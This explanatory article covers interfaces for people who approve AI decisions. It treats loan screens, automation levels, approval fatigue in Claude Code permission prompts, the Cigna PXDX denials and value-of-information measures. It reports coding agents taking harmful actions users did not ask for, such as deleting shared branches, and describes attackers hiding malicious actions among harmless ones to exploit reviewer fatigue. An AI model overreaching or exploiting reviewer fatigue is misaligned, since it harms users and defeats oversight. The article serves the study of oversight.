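# Designing interfaces that show human reviewers of AI decisions only what matters and a few options

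## What does it mean to limit what a reviewer sees and can choose?

Many organisations now let an AI system propose a decision but require a person to approve it before it takes effect. This reviewer seldom sees everything the system worked from. The screen's designer chooses which facts and courses of action to show, and the screen usually gives a reason for the option the system recommends or ranks first. Research on these interfaces concerns how to choose what to show so that the reviewer makes better decisions, or at least is still the one deciding.

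In business lending, for example, AI tools now score borrowers and draft loan memos before a banker looks at the request, often at banks that have not updated their rules to match, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026). Bank leaders have begun to worry that inattentive staff will miss the mistakes of models that are right most of the time, Crosman reports in *Another potential AI problem* (2026).

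### One loan, two screens

In an invented example, a bakery asks a bank for $80,000 over five years to open a second shop. An AI model estimates a 4 percent chance of default, which is below the bank's 6 percent limit, so the system recommends lending. A loan officer has to approve or reject that recommendation. In an email on page 31 of the 46-page file, the owner mentions in passing that a hotel that buys 40 percent of the bakery's bread will stop ordering in the spring. The model takes accounts and repayment records as input, but not emails.

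The bank could put this application in front of the officer in at least two ways.

| | Full-file screen | Short screen |
|---|---|---|
| Information | All 46 pages: accounts, tax returns, bank statements, credit history, business plan, correspondence | Sales rose 12 percent last year. No missed payment in five years. Repayments would take 30 percent of the monthly cash surplus. |
| Options | Lend $80,000; lend a smaller sum; lend with a guarantor; ask for more documents; decline | Lend $80,000 (recommended); decline |
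| Case for the preferred option | None. The 4 percent estimate appears among the other figures. | "The predicted chance of default is 4 percent, below the bank's limit of 6 percent." |

The officer can finish in a minute with the short screen. Its three facts are true and relevant, and an officer who has only those facts will reasonably lend. An officer with the full file could find the email, call the owner, and perhaps offer $40,000 instead. But an officer with thirty such files to clear by Friday may never reach the email on page 31, even though the full file includes it.

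The rows of the table are the three things an interface controls: the information shown, the options offered, and the case made for the preferred option.

Laboratory studies tend to fix the information in advance. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy from eleven features, such as loan amount, income and credit history, shown both as a table and as text. Nothing else could matter, which made the task easy to score but rather unlike real lending. Loan officers also use what economists call soft information, meaning facts that aren't supplied as database entries. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied a financial technology company whose loan officers make decisions based on AI recommendations and write comments while doing so. Liu's (2026) discussion slides on the paper report that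 these comments cover business prospects, family support, explanations of a lawsuit or a cash-flow problem, and referrals. The hotel email is also soft information, as are the exceptional circumstances that a loan officer weighs before approving or overriding a model in *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), such as a recent job change or a temporary hardship.

Options are easier to overlook, because nothing on the screen shows that a button is missing. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested the effect of one option in *Machine + Man*. They worked with a company that supplies lenders with machine-generated credit scores, and gave a randomly chosen half of a large group of lenders a slider for building their own judgement into the score. Both groups had the same kind of model, but only the lenders with the slider could answer "roughly right, but a bit too high" inside the platform. The bakery's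 officer is like the lenders without it. An officer who reads the email and concludes that $80,000 is too much but $40,000 is fine cannot record that judgement on the short screen, and has to choose between lending and declining.

The explanation given for an option can change what people decide even when the prediction stays the same. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders and could use an AI's predictions of default. When explanations revealed that the AI marked down non-White or female borrowers, participants more often overrode its recommendation, although following it would have maximised profit. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment wanted the predictions but avoided the explanations.

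### The Sheridan and Verplank scale

The usual vocabulary for dividing a decision between person and machine comes from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. The descriptions below paraphrase the version in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), and the right-hand column applies each level to the bakery.

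| Level | What the computer does | In the loan office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The officer reads the file and decides without software |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | The screen lists all five things the bank could do |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few | The screen lists lending $80,000, lending $40,000 and declining |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | The screen marks "lend $80,000" as the recommendation |
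| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | One click sends the loan agreement |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The agreement goes out at five o'clock unless the officer stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The officer gets a notice of each loan made |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | The officer can look the loan up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if the computer so decides | The officer hears only of loans that the software flags |
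| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The bank has no loan officer |

The full-file screen is at level 2. The short screen is at level 4, or at level 5 if the click also releases the money. Most of the interesting design choices for a reviewer fall between levels 2 and 5, where a person must act before anything happens. From level 6 upward, the system goes ahead if the person does nothing.

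At Level 3, the officer still chooses freely among several options, which makes this level look like the mildest step on the scale, but the officer cannot choose the best option if it is not on the list. How much that matters depends on how the software builds the list. Statisticians can build a list, called a prediction set, that contains the right answer in a known share of cases.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, offer a modern counterpart for AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as clicking, browsing and running code as well as producing text. They grade an agent by the role left to its user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. These roles range from the operator, who directs all the work, to the observer, who can only watch. When the user is an approver, the agent works alone and asks for a go-ahead only in risky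 situations specified beforehand. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting organisations' in-house agents by risk, adopts the five levels and traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank.

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent still has little autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before each action. In the bakery example, a better credit model may be a good reason to give the officer less to do, but somebody at the bank still has to decide that, and could decide otherwise with the same model.

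### Automating the facts and automating the choice

The ten levels grade who chooses and who acts. They do not register who gathered the facts, or who boiled them down. Parasuraman and colleagues filled this gap by dividing what a system does into four classes of function, each of which designers can automate to a different degree. In the loan office the four look like this:

- Information acquisition is the collecting of bank statements and credit records.
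- Information analysis turns them into a growth rate and a 4 percent chance of default.
- Decision and action selection is the choice between lending and declining.
- Action implementation sends out the agreement.

If the bank becomes uneasy about steering its officers, it might delete the word "recommended" and the sentence that argues for lending, and restore the missing options so that the officer again has all five. The system would then drop to level 2 on the ten-level scale, and the officer's choice would be as free as the bank can make it. But the screen would still show the same three facts, and the officer would still lend because the email isn't among them. A bank can truthfully report that a human makes every lending decision while its software determines what that person knows about the borrower.

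The 2000 paper includes a warning that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". An officer with the full file can investigate a bakery, while one with the short screen assesses only a summary of it. That is a different job and requires different skills, mainly a sense of what a summary is likely to leave out.

### Four terms for how review goes wrong or right

Rubber-stamping means approving proposals without an examination that could have led to a different answer. A loan officer who clicks "lend" on every application without reading it is rubber-stamping. So is one who reads each short screen carefully but would never refuse a loan, whatever the screen showed. The term describes how the officer works, not how the loans turn out. If the model is right about 95 applications in 100, an officer who rubber-stamps its proposals will also be right about 95 and will have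 a high accuracy rate in the bank's statistics.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. An officer shows it if they plan to read the correspondence but close the file without doing so because the system recommended lending. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists it among several biases that interfere with oversight. Another is anchoring, in which people agree more readily with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own.

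Overreliance, the result to worry about, means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, and *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) uses the word in the same sense. If the bakery cannot keep up its repayments without the hotel, the officer who lent the full $80,000 overrelied. Automation bias often leads to overreliance, but an officer may also examine the case honestly, find the stated reason convincing, and accept a bad recommendation because of it. A different screen might have helped that officer, even though more diligence would not have.

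Complementarity means that a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) compares it with three other possibilities. Suppose the officer alone gets 80 of 100 applications right and the model alone gets 88. If they get 92 together, that is complementarity. If they get 85, the model has improved the officer's decisions (augmentation), but the bank would have done better to let the model decide alone (automation). If they get 75, the model has made the officer's decisions worse (impairment).

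Augmentation and complementarity are different, though people often confuse them. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), the information systems researcher Tian Lu describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically than when they accepted them automatically. This result supports critical evaluation, but to show complementarity, the officer and the AI together would also have to outperform both the AI alone and the officer alone.

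### Leaving something out is part of deciding

If the officer is shown everything, the officer has to do the filtering, in a hurry and by whatever shortcut is to hand, because nobody can read everything. AI agents are the extreme case. As Mitchell and colleagues describe, the overseer of an agent has to follow its written reasoning, the tools it picks, its plans and its exchanges with other components, and all of this arrives faster than a person can meaningfully review it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 developers who use coding agents in their work. The developers had settled for efficient oversight over perfect oversight, and some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The sample is narrow, since twelve of the 17 worked at the researchers' own company, but these were experienced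 people who use agents heavily, and others would probably cope less well.

So someone has to leave something out, and whoever does takes over part of the decision. If the hotel email would have changed the officer's mind, the person or program that kept it off the screen settled the loan, whereas leaving it out did no harm if it would have changed nothing. Decision theorists measure this as the value of information, which is how much the expected result improves when someone decides with a fact instead of without it. But working out which facts would change the decision takes a judgement about the bakery, and the bank employs the officer to make that judgement.

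In practice the bank's designers will probably write a rule, and a natural one is to show the three inputs that moved the model's estimate most. The email would never appear under that rule, because it was never an input. Any filter that ranks facts by their weight in the model will drop whatever the model failed to take into account, which is the evidence an officer could have used to correct the estimate.

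The same rule causes a less obvious problem. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* analyses the effects of correlation neglect, in which a person does not allow for the overlap between their own information and the AI's. In the paper's example, a physician does not realise that an AI recommendation already incorporates key test results, and so counts them again. The bakery's officer sees rising sales, a clean payment record and a 4 percent chance of default, and treats them as separate reasons to lend. But the model computed the 4 percent from the sales and the payment record, so the officer counts the same evidence twice and feels more confident than it warrants.

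A bank could reverse the rule and fill the three slots with material the model did not use, such as correspondence, site visits and the owner's account of a bad quarter. With that screen, the officer might well have caught the problem with the hotel. But the screen would leave out the sales figures, so the officer would have to take the 4 percent on trust.

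## How can one tell whether reviewers check or merely approve?

One loan officer accepts the model's 4 percent figure without checking it, while another compares it with the file. Both may click "lend" on the same applications, and the bank records only the clicks, so it has to measure something else to tell the officers apart. The most detailed figures on this problem come from software development, where AI agents ask people for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day.

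Anthropic's Claude Code is an AI agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In manual mode, unless the user changes the settings, it shows a prompt asking permission before each risky action. Users approve 97 percent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks.

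The 97 percent excludes users who approve everything in advance, because they see no prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts, and 62 percent of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Approving in advance has caused problems. Of the 290 reports analysed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect.

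Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve one thing after another stop paying close attention. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee called reading every request exhausting, and another said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. In the survey, 47.7 percent said that they read requests carefully, 20.6 percent that they approve by default, and 33.6 percent that they had become less careful over time. But these are self-reports, and people who have stopped paying attention can't reliably report that they have.

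### Why an approval rate proves little

Careful and careless reviewers can both approve 97 percent of requests, so that rate alone doesn't prove rubber-stamping. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous. A careful reviewer rejects 30, including all 10 dangerous ones. A careless reviewer rejects 30 at random, and so catches 0.3 dangerous requests on average. The table adds two more reviewers, one who approves everything and one who rejects only the most glaring request.

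| Reviewer | Requests rejected | Dangerous requests caught | Approval rate | Correct decisions | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 30 | 10 of 10 | 97% | 98.0% | 10 of 30 |
| Careless, rejects at random | 30 | 0.3 of 10 on average | 97% | 96.1% | 0.3 of 30 on average |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 of 10 | 100% | 99.0% | None made |
| Stops one glaring request | 1 | 1 of 10 | 99.9% | 99.1% | 1 of 1 |

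The careless reviewer has about a 74 percent chance of catching no dangerous requests. Yet a manager who looked only at approval rates would see no difference between this reviewer and the careful one. Counting correct decisions is, if anything, worse, because the careful reviewer scores below the one who approves everything. Stopping 20 safe requests counts as 20 mistakes for the careful reviewer, while letting all 10 dangerous ones through counts as only 10 for the other. This count gives a needless interruption the same weight as a deleted database, which does more harm.

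An approval rate becomes informative once somebody knows how many requests were dangerous. If 50 were dangerous, 30 rejections would prove that at least 20 dangerous requests got through. In ordinary use, nobody knows that number. Anthropic's earlier article reported an approval rate of 93 percent, and the later one reported 97 percent. The increase could mean that users became lazier, that Claude proposed fewer bad commands, or that the mix of prompts changed.

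### One dangerous command per session

A seeded error is a known mistake placed among real cases to see whether reviewers catch it, so nobody has to guess how many errors there were. Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approval did no damage.

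The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. They blocked about 17 percent early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a language model decides whether an action may go ahead. The model blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent.

Real users reject 3 percent of prompts, and a person who rejected that share at random would catch 3 percent of dangerous commands. The testers did better than that overall, but only slightly better after 50 prompts. They also added little to the automated check, which had missed only 6 of the commands they blocked. Letting either the tester or the check stop a command would have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943.

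The check also shows that a high approval rate need not mean a reviewer is merely approving. In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions from its own staff, Anthropic found that the check wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. If both rates carried over to the 1,000 requests in the example, the check would stop about 9 of the 10 dangerous requests and 4 safe ones. It would approve nearly 99 percent of all requests, a higher share than the human users approve, yet catch far more of the dangerous ones than they do.

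It is uncertain how far the 13.6 percent applies to real programmers. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no project of their own to lose, which probably made them careless. They also knew they were being assessed, which may have made them more careful than usual. The drop from 17 to 5 percent looks like fatigue, but some of it may come from differences in who reached the later prompts, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

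Anthropic was also arguing for auto mode when it published the study. The article announced that auto mode would become the default and reported that business customers who adopted it produce about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed code changes). The "clearly dangerous" commands may also have been easy for the check to catch. An earlier version missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic wrote then that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

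Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of the manually approved ones contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. These users did have something to lose, but they chose their own mode. Those who chose manual approval may do different work from those who chose auto mode, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

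An independent experiment produced a catch rate more than four times that of Anthropic's testers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the agent should have done. Participants who had to decide on each action approved 96 of the 238 actions that overreached, or 40.3 percent, and so stopped about 60 percent. The most likely reason for the higher rate is that Yan's participants had few prompts to read, more than a third of which were bad, while Anthropic's testers met one bad prompt in a whole session. Neither number is a general human catch rate, so an organisation that wants to know how well its own reviewers do has to test them at something like their real workload.

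### When more prompts make review worse

If attention runs down with use, a system that asks about everything can be less safe than one that asks less often. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, worked this out in a simulation. The chance that the reviewer correctly judges a dangerous action after *n* earlier requests is

r(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)),

where *C* is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. With *C* = 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests, catches half of the dangerous actions after 50, and levels off at one in five after 65. Turan applied this rule to 125 coding-agent actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge. When the system sent every action to the reviewer, 57 percent of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent the riskiest-looking 64 percent, 42 percent got through. Below that share, the system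 itself let too many dangerous actions pass without asking.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, so the result shows that extra prompts *can* backfire, but not that they do so at any particular number. The curve also overestimates human reviewers, since even early in a session, Anthropic's testers caught a smaller share of dangerous commands than Turan's reviewer does when completely worn out.

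Attackers can exploit the same fatigue. In Turan's simulation, an attacker who hides a malicious action among 50 harmless ones gets it past the tired reviewer 40 percent of the time if the system sends nearly every action for review. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates such attacks, which are designed to cause approval fatigue.

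### Why plans may get more scrutiny than single actions

The same population of users rejects 3 percent of prompts and 39 percent of plans. Anthropic did not test why, so any explanation is interpretation. Volume may be one reason, since a plan comes once per task and a prompt may come every few seconds. A plan also describes the work in terms the user cares about, such as which feature to build and how, whereas a prompt usually shows a line of code. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's user is trying to do their own work while supervising. Reading the plan helps with both, but after a hundred prompts, reading another mostly delays the work.

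Users may often reject a plan for reasons that have little to do with checking it, such as wanting a different layout or remembering another requirement. The share of plans that users want to change is probably far higher than the share of commands that would do damage, so users would reject plans more often even if they read both equally well. Anthropic's experiment swapped a command, not a plan, so we can't tell from these data whether the users who reject 39 percent of plans would notice a dangerous step in the middle of one.

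A "no" to a single prompt is also ambiguous, because the user may object to the command or to the whole direction of the work. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let people say which. Many users express the larger objection outside the prompt. In the survey, 69.2 percent said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents while the agents are working, and 52.3 percent said they check the result afterward. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. A team that counted only answers to prompts would rate these users as its worst reviewers, perhaps wrongly. However, interrupting the agent is too late if a command has already deleted something.

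### What a catch rate can miss

The catch rate on seeded errors is the best available measure, because it tests directly whether a reviewer would have stopped a bad proposal, but it depends on which errors the tester plants. Anyone who reads a command that wipes a disk can easily recognise the problem. Anthropic's own log of incidents contains subtler errors. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), and it tried to delete the shared copies on the server when the user may have meant only those on their own machine. A reviewer who catches every disk-wiping command could still miss this. Similarly, a bank that seeds loan files with absurd incomes tests whether its officers are paying attention, but not whether they would notice a lost customer.

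The seeded error must also be one the reviewer could have found. If the bank plants the hotel email in a test file but shows officers the short screen, which omits all correspondence, every officer will fail because the screen hides the error.

The number of seeded errors each reviewer sees also matters. Anthropic showed each tester one dangerous command, which is enough to estimate a rate for a thousand people but not to judge any one of them. Even ten seeded errors per officer give only a rough estimate. If an officer catches seven, the 95 percent confidence interval for that officer's true catch rate runs from about 35 to 93 percent. The bank could plant more errors, which would make reviewers more alert. That is good, but the test would no longer measure how they behave on an ordinary day. The catch rate also needs to be reported with the share of good proposals the reviewer wrongly stops,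 because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every seeded error.

### Time per case, and the doctors at Cigna

Review time is easier to measure, since most software already records it. The best-known use of this measure comes from health insurance. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a system called PXDX at Cigna, one of the largest insurers in the United States. The system compared each claim with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for each diagnosis, and flagged mismatches for denial. A company doctor, acting as the reviewer, then signed the denials in batches.

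According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at that pace. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to process 50 claims. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system existed to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and it disputed that its doctors rejected claims without examining them.

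Nobody can open and read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so a time that short is strong evidence against real review. A long time is much weaker evidence of review, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. Averages can also mislead, because some cases need only a moment, such as a programmer's approval of a command that reads a file and changes nothing. A reviewer who spends one second on each of 99 trivial cases and five minutes on a harder one averages about four seconds, and may be reviewing well. Once reviewers know that a manager is watching for short times, they can wait before they click. Cigna's managers tracked speed for its own sake, and sent medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their cases.

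Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case go ahead. The judge dismissed all the claims for the denied benefits themselves but, as Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) noted, allowed the patients to amend them. The judge also dismissed three patients' other claims because Cigna had produced unrebutted evidence that PXDX never processed their bills.

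The remaining patients could continue to argue that Cigna had broken its duties under its insurance plans and violated California law. The plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors did so by signing the denials. The judge rejected the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and considered 1.2 seconds too short even for a doctor to oversee the algorithm.

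At that stage a judge must assume that the patients' allegations are true, so the order does not establish what happened at Cigna. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied breaking the law on benefit plans and denied that PXDX is an "algorithm". By August 2026, after the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), two named plaintiffs remained. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which also mentions a parallel class action in Connecticut. The court had set the California trial for 30 November 2027.

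### Whether the overrides are right

When reviewers override the system, meaning they depart from what it proposed, they should be right more often than chance if they are really checking. In the example of the 1,000 requests, both reviewers rejected 30, but one in three of the careful reviewer's rejections was right, compared with one in a hundred for the careless reviewer.

This measure favors reviewers who rarely reject anything. The reviewer who stopped only the most obvious dangerous request gets a perfect score despite letting nine others through. The measure can also be too harsh on the careful reviewer, whose 20 needless rejections may be acceptable for the sake of catching all 10 dangerous requests.

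Often the organisation never learns whether a decision was right. If the loan officer overrides the model and declines the bakery's loan, the bank will not find out whether the owner would have repaid. Complaints and appeals are a poor substitute for that knowledge. Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PXDX denial, so appeals could reverse at most 5 percent of denials, however many were wrong. One patient appealed the denial of a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, partly because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been medically necessary, and Cigna paid. An internal audit that relied on the second doctor's review would have counted the original denial as correct.

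A bank could do better by giving a second officer a random sample of files, including approved ones, with the first officer's decision hidden. This would catch bad approvals, which a count of overrides misses. But the officers may disagree because they tolerate different amounts of risk rather than because one was careless. Turan had a language model label the 125 agent actions in three roles. It labeled 87 safe in the pragmatic role but only 45 in the cautious role. Human officers may agree more or less than this. When they disagree about a loan, the bank needs a written lending policy before it can call either one wrong.

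## Which information bears on a decision, and does showing only that help?

A loan officer can catch a bad loan only if the screen shows some sign of the problem, so a bank that shortens its screens has to choose carefully what to keep. Decision theorists would keep any fact that could change which option is best, given what the officer already knows. They call the amount a fact is expected to improve the decision its value of information.

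### What a fact is worth

Suppose a lender's applicants are riskier than the bakery, and 80 percent of them would repay. The lender earns $10,000 when a customer repays, loses $50,000 when one doesn't, and neither gains nor loses by declining. Lending to everyone would lose an average of $2,000 per applicant (0.8 × $10,000 − 0.2 × $50,000 = −$2,000). Without more information, the lender should decline everyone, for an expected result of $0. Lending has a positive expected return only when the chance of repayment exceeds five in six, or about 83.3 percent.

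Suppose an officer can phone the applicant's largest customers and ask whether they will keep buying. Ninety percent of the applicants who would repay pass this check, and so do 30 percent of those who would default.

| Per 100 applicants | Would repay | Would default | Chance of repayment | Result of lending to the whole group | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 72 | 6 | 92.3% | +420 | Lend |
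| Fail | 8 | 14 | 36.4% | −620 | Decline |

The officer lends to those who pass and declines the rest, which earns $420,000 per 100 applicants, or $4,200 each. The result without the check was 0, so the value of the information is $4,200 per applicant, which is the most the lender should pay for it. Perfect foresight would be worth $8,000 per applicant, because the officer would then lend only to the 80 good applicants.

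A fact can be true and related to repayment without improving the decision. It may repeat information the officer already has. If the screen shows the result of the phone call under its own name and again inside a "business stability score", the repetition leaves the expected result at 4.2. A new fact can also be too weak to change the decision. Suppose nobody has phoned any customers, and 60 percent of good applicants and 50 percent of bad ones have an up-to-date website. Having a website raises the chance of repayment from 80 to 82.8 percent, and lacking one lowers it to 76.2 percent. Both are below the 83.3 percent needed to approve the loan, so the officer declines either way.

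But a fact that fails this test by itself can still matter in combination with another, so a designer who scores facts one at a time could wrongly discard both. Suppose the same 60 and 50 percent belong to a trade association, and that membership is independent of having a website within each group. An applicant with both has an 85.2 percent chance of repaying, which is enough to lend, and the two facts together are worth 0.38. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives a medical example. A disease affects one patient in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI, working from separate evidence, each flag 70 percent of sick patients and 1 percent of healthy ones. One flag means a 6.5 percent chance of disease, and two mean 83.1 percent.

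A fact's value also depends on which options the reviewer has. The bakery's bank has a limit of 6 percent on the estimated chance of default. If the loan officer can only lend or decline, a rise in the estimate from 4 to 5 percent doesn't change the decision. It might well matter if the officer could also ask for a guarantor. Removing options therefore makes part of the file irrelevant, at least in theory.

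### What the reviewer does not already use

The lender in the example started with nothing but the 80 percent. Experienced officers start with much more, and a fact they already take into account is no more use to them than a copy. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure what is left over. They reason that if reviewers use a fact, the fact should leave a trace in their decisions. The human-complementary value of a fact *V* is then

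*R*(*D* and *V*) − *R*(*D*),

where *D* stands for the reviewers' own decisions and *R* for the best average result that an ideal reasoner could get from the information in brackets.

To estimate how much a fact could add to reviewers' decisions, an analyst uses records of past cases to train two statistical models. One predicts outcomes from the decisions alone, and the other predicts them from the decisions plus the fact. The analyst then finds the best choice under each model for every past case and averages the difference in payoff. An average near zero means that the fact is useless or that reviewers already use it or something equivalent. The same method can estimate how much the reviewers' decisions add to the AI's predictions.

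Guo and colleagues applied the method to an earlier study in which people judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65 percent of the available information value, and people's unaided judgements about 15 percent. After people had seen the AI's predictions, their judgements still contained only about 30 percent, so they were leaving much of the available information unused. A flickering face in the video could add more to people's judgements than to the AI's predictions, which makes it a good thing to point out to a person.

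The same idea can rank the items on a screen. A common explanation method called SHAP splits an AI's prediction among its inputs. For example, a house buyer might see that the lack of a fireplace took $13,300 off the estimate. Guo and colleagues' version, ILIV-SHAP, instead splits up what the prediction adds to human judgement. An input that accounts for much of this scores highly, even if another input moved the prediction further.

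They tested it on 421 people in the United States who guessed the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa. Each person guessed 12 prices from six features, then saw an AI's prediction for each house and guessed again. The researchers disguised two of the features, the year of remodelling and a quality rating, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", with rescaled numbers, so that people would struggle to interpret them. One AI used all six features. The other used only the four that people could understand, so its predictions gave them less new information. The researchers added noise to the first AI's data to keep the two about equally accurate.

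With the better-informed AI, people's average error, as a percentage of the house price, fell by 5.96 points when they saw only the prediction and by 5.88 points when they also saw a SHAP explanation, so the ordinary explanation didn't help. When ILIV-SHAP also ranked and highlighted the features, error fell by 6.94 points, about one point more. With the other AI, the highlighted version reduced error by only 5.31 points, less than that AI's average of 5.96 across all three displays. Highlights may do some harm when there is little useful information to point out.

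The one-point gain is modest, and the researchers had planted the information that people lacked. They call the experiment a proof of concept. The screen also kept all six features in view, so the result supports pointing out the right facts but doesn't show whether removing the others would help.

### Why an ideal reasoner would want the whole file

In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell proved that dropping or scrambling parts of a body of information never improves a perfect reasoner's decisions on average. The bakery's three-fact screen is a reduced version of the 46-page file. An ideal officer who could read without spending time or effort would do at least as well with the whole file, because they would give the useless pages no weight.

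*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) applies the theorem to explanations. An explanation that software computes from a case's features and the model's prediction cannot contain any information about the case that wasn't already in them, so it adds nothing for a perfect reasoner who has both. If explanations or filters help people, it is because people can't extract everything from the information in front of them.

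The ideal reasoner is still useful for estimating the most that an interface could improve decisions. Guo, Ustun and Hullman consider a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. Using hospital records, they estimate that perfect use of the patient's data would improve the average result by about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, a quarter of what the doctor could get by treating every patient alike. A designer can work out this figure before building anything. If it is close to zero, no screen design will improve decisions much.

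Officers differ from the ideal reasoner in at least two ways. They have limited time and attention, and they often don't know how one piece of evidence relates to another. The second problem can make extra information harmful even when reading it takes no time or attention. For example, the applicant with a website has an 82.8 percent chance of repaying, and an ideal officer would decline. An AI score based only on the website wouldn't change that decision. But a real officer might treat the website and the good score as two separate signs. Counting the website twice gives 85.2 percent, so the officer lends. Of every 100 applicants, 58 have a website, and 10 of those will default. The lender makes 480 on the other 48 and loses 500 on the defaults, an average loss of 0.2 per applicant across all 100, compared with 0 from declining.

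That is correlation neglect, and *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* works out when it does more harm than the AI does good. The paper treats the person and the AI as each averaging a number of clues from a common pool, and writes λ for the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If λ is below one half, even a weak AI helps someone who counts the shared clues twice. If λ is above one half, the AI helps only when its precision (the inverse of its error variance) is greater than

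(2λ − 1) × (precision of background knowledge + precision of the person's own clues).

If the background knowledge and the officer's clues are equally precise, and the officer already has 60 percent of the AI's clues, the AI makes the officer's decisions worse until its precision reaches 40 percent of the officer's own. With enough overlap between their clues, the pair never beats the better of the two working alone.

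Radiologists seem to behave somewhat like this simplified model. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays either alone or with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers judged the readings against the combined opinion of five senior specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Its predictions still did not improve their diagnoses on average, but the clinical history did.

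The AI's predictions helped when the AI was very confident and hurt when it was unsure, but these opposing effects were hidden in the average. Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists treated the AI's predictions as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray. The radiologists also gave the AI too little weight, which is the reverse of automation bias. In the researchers' analysis, giving the AI too little weight could only have reduced its benefit, so some diagnoses got worse because the radiologists treated the predictions as independent.

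### Experiments on too much information

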